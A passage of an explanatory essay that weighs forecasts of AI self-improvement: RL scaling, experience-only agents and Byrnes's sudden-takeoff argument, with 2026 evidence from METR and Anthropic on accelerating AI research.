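| It works but scales poorly | The cost of training and of long answers | Slower progress with high running costs |
| It is not enough, and a brain-like algorithm is missing | A discovery that nobody can schedule | A late start, then a very fast rise on little hardware |
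| Learning from experience alone is enough | Simulators and the speed of real-world feedback | Fast where a computer can simulate the task, slower elsewhere |

### If the current recipe is enough

If RL on top of pretraining is enough, companies need more computing power, more tasks for models to practise on, and verifiers that stay reliable as the tasks get harder, rather than a scientific breakthrough. Better models can help with all three by designing chips, writing tasks and checking answers, so each generation could make the next one arrive sooner.

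The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), made a simple extrapolation from a trend in Anthropic's internal data. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend may slow before then, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest to check.

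Even if AI did all the research, progress might not keep accelerating, because later improvements may take more work to find. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between this growing difficulty and the faster research that better AI makes possible. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each generation makes research 20% faster. If each generation also needs 10% more work than the last, the second takes 0.92 years and the tenth takes 0.46. If each needs 30% more work, the second takes 1.08 years and the tenth takes about 2.1. The second generation arrives only two months later in the slower case, so early measurements could easily fail to distinguish the two cases.

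### If RL works but scales poorly

Ord expects the cheap gains from RL to run out, leaving companies to rely on models that produce longer and more expensive answers. An AI system doing research produces extremely long answers, so this would directly affect self-improvement. A company might have a system that can do the work of a good researcher but be able to afford to run only a few copies.

So far, companies have found the money to pay for more computation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because three years of it would multiply revenue by 512, so rising revenue can postpone the problem of cost for only a few years.

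Progress also sped up around the time companies turned to RL. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus on RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures. On three of them, a separate trend for reasoning models fit the data best, and it rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The fourth showed no acceleration.

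These results don't isolate the effect of RL, because companies also began using more computation to answer questions at about the same time. They don't refute Ord either, since he expected RL to produce large gains at first.

### If experience alone is enough

If Ineffable Intelligence is right that agents don't need human data, those agents can improve themselves only as fast as they can get informative experience. A computer can generate endless experience of mathematics or programming, but someone has to make a new material before an agent can learn how strong it is. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of Genewein and colleagues' report, calls the speed of real-world experiments the "Embodied Bottleneck".

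Digital agents can partly get around this by sharing what they learn. Ten thousand robots could collect about 27 years of experience in a day, and every robot could then train on all of it. But Genewein and colleagues warn that an agent sometimes can't learn what to do just by observing another agent's experience. Adding robots also cannot shorten a process that takes a fixed time, such as the growth of a crop.

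AI research gives both fast and slow feedback. An agent could practise on small models that train in hours, but it would have to wait much longer to learn whether its ideas work in the largest ones. It would also begin without any human knowledge, so it might look unimpressive for years. It would then have no obvious reason to stop at human level, just as AlphaZero did not stop at the level of the best Go players.

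### Byrnes's argument for a sudden rise

Byrnes expects a slow start for a different reason. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that today's methods will never produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but that it will arrive very suddenly once someone finds the right algorithm. ("Foom" is slang for such a sudden rise.) His argument has six steps:

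1. Language models will not reach superintelligence, even with RLVR. Their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling.
2. A better algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one. It must be fairly simple, since its design fits in a small genome and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet the same design invented farming, science and rockets.
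3. The algorithm needs little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could even train it from scratch.
4. Once a brain-like AI can do anything impressive that language models cannot, it is almost finished. Turning it into a superintelligence might take from 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions.
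5. Developers can easily improve on the brain. They can add neurons, run the AI faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learn.
6. Superintelligence therefore arrives within about two years of the time when the new approach still seems irrelevant. A single training run might be enough.

The argument depends mostly on the step from impressive AI to superintelligence. Language models became useful quickly because they could copy what people had written. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would instead have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in Go. Anything that could stop it from surpassing people would probably have stopped it earlier, before it did anything useful. Most of the difficult research would be over by the time anyone noticed it.

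His figures for computation are at least consistent with one another. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and he expects a brain-like AI to need 1,000 times fewer, or 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish in about 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. One of his critics estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, 15 times as many. Running that many operations would still have cost only about $200,000 in 2025. If either figure is right, thousands of organisations could afford to train such a system, but both depend on uncertain estimates of what the brain computes.

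Byrnes does not need recursive self-improvement to reach his conclusion. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect language models to improve themselves rapidly usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that large numbers of AIs doing research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a small human team could produce an equally rapid rise in AI capability. AI might then improve itself further, but he thinks this would only shorten a rise that was already short.

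Someone can therefore doubt today's RL without expecting slow change. Byrnes would still expect a sudden rise in AI capability even if language models stopped improving tomorrow. In 2025 he estimated that this rise was probably 5 to 25 years away. His doubts also don't extend to RL in the broad sense, because he thinks inborn rewards guide what the brain thinks and does.

### Objections to the sudden rise

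The most common objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The example shows only that simple ideas can go unnoticed. The brain is better evidence that such an algorithm remains to be found, although another commenter thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets.

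A commenter raises a more serious objection, that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first. The commenter expects a company to run an inefficient version in a huge data centre, and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The rise to superintelligence would then be visible, and the companies with the most computing power would lead it.

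The same critic disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. In both chess and Go, programs took many years to go from weak to superhuman play. The critic estimates that, even with AlphaZero's method, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. A company with spare data centres could supply that quickly, but a small team with one graphics card could not.

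Another commenter argues that evolution can only build a complicated organ through steps that are each useful. So if the brain's algorithm contains 20 separate innovations, an AI with five of them should already be somewhat intelligent, and finding the other 15 could take a long time. Byrnes replies that an AI with five might still do nothing that language models cannot. A third commenter adds that a copy of a finished steam engine may do nothing until engineers add the last part. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that a sudden rise is possible. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years requires nearly all of the innovations to be in place before the AI does anything new, and he has no direct evidence for that.

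Developers could also make the rise more gradual by combining the new algorithm with imitation. Byrnes doubts this would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and Byrnes thinks a habit of repeating Bob would only get in her way. His critic replies that the question is whether developers can benefit from human data, not whether people learn by copying. The critic seems right, since AlphaProof learned from human proofs before it generated its own.

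The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that language models will never be enough, which he states as a belief without arguing for it. He expected them to remain research tools, like programming libraries and search engines. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might remain unsolved even after billions of dollars of effort. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. This does not refute him, because a proof is easy to check, and his own test is whether an AI can build a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue without any help. But it makes it more likely that language models will help find the algorithm he thinks is missing, in which case self-improvement may not start late.

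### How a limited method can speed up AI research

AI research can accelerate even if RL is a poor basis for general intelligence, because RL has to improve only enough of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and running tests take 80 of them, and choosing questions and interpreting results take the other 20. If RL-trained models do the coding and testing 10 times faster, that part takes 8 days and the project takes 28, so the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. In general,

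speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

where f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making the automated work faster soon stops helping, but automating more of the work raises the limit on how much AI can speed up a project. If coding is 80% of the work, even instant coding would make the project at most five times faster. To go further, AI would have to take over some of the judgement that RL has trouble teaching. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reasons similarly that if coding used to take half of Anthropic staff's time and each project still needs the same amount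 of other work, faster coding can at most double the useful code they produce. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A company that writes many times more code than before may therefore have sped up its research by much less.

The formula leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Experiments also need chips, so faster programmers may spend more time waiting for them. But researchers can change how they work, for example by running small tests of 20 ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one.

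### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside evidence, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

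The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

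METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The formula gives the same result whether half of the work goes 10 times faster or 80% of it goes 2.25 times faster, so the estimate does not show how much of the research AI can do. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

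According to Mowshowitz, the substantial acceleration surprised METR's own team. This makes it less likely that the researchers' hopes biased the result. He also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone, because some of the evidence comes from stronger, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

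The headline estimate does not separate the contributions of RL and pretraining, although METR had access to data on both. It covers well-specified tasks, where RLVR works best. The estimate is consistent with RL speeding up the checkable part of research, but pretraining, better tools or more computation per answer could have produced the same pattern.

Anthropic's position changed during the year. Its safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private version of that document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*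 (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the claim is partly a forecast. Anthropic did not attribute any of the acceleration to RL in particular.

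In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computation and investment. But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

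The two statements may not conflict. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company could need AI to do more and more of the work just to keep its old pace. They may also measure different things, since METR compared rates of progress at Anthropic, while the 88% figure describes how people and AI share the coding at Google DeepMind.

Companies could also decide to go more slowly than the technology allows, which none of the four forecasts accounts for. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that while METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

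### Routes that do not depend on RL alone

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new kinds of algorithm, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. RL could contribute to each, but none requires RL to be sufficient by itself.

The earlier report by Genewein and colleagues explains why more computing power might be enough. A company with one human-level AI could run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Together they could amount to a superintelligence even if no copy was smarter than a typical human. The company would need enough chips and electricity to run the copies and a way to organise their work, but not a better way to train them.

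The way AI agents are organised could bring further gains. People can talk to only a few others at once, so large companies have layers of managers. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee. Agents could also specialise, as people do, and use the time they saved for more specialised work. It is unclear how much a group of identical models would gain from this, because human groups benefit partly from their members' different knowledge and views.

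Recursive self-improvement can work in several ways. AI can design better programs and chips for its successors. It can also leave behind useful data, such as proofs, software tools or notes, that saves later agents from repeating the work. Because agents can look this material up, it can make a system more capable without further training. Both routes depend on whether the new design or tool is good, not on whether RL, imitation or a long search produced it.

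Progress on one route can help the others. For example, if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm is missing, a large, well-organised group of language-model agents might be the first to find it.
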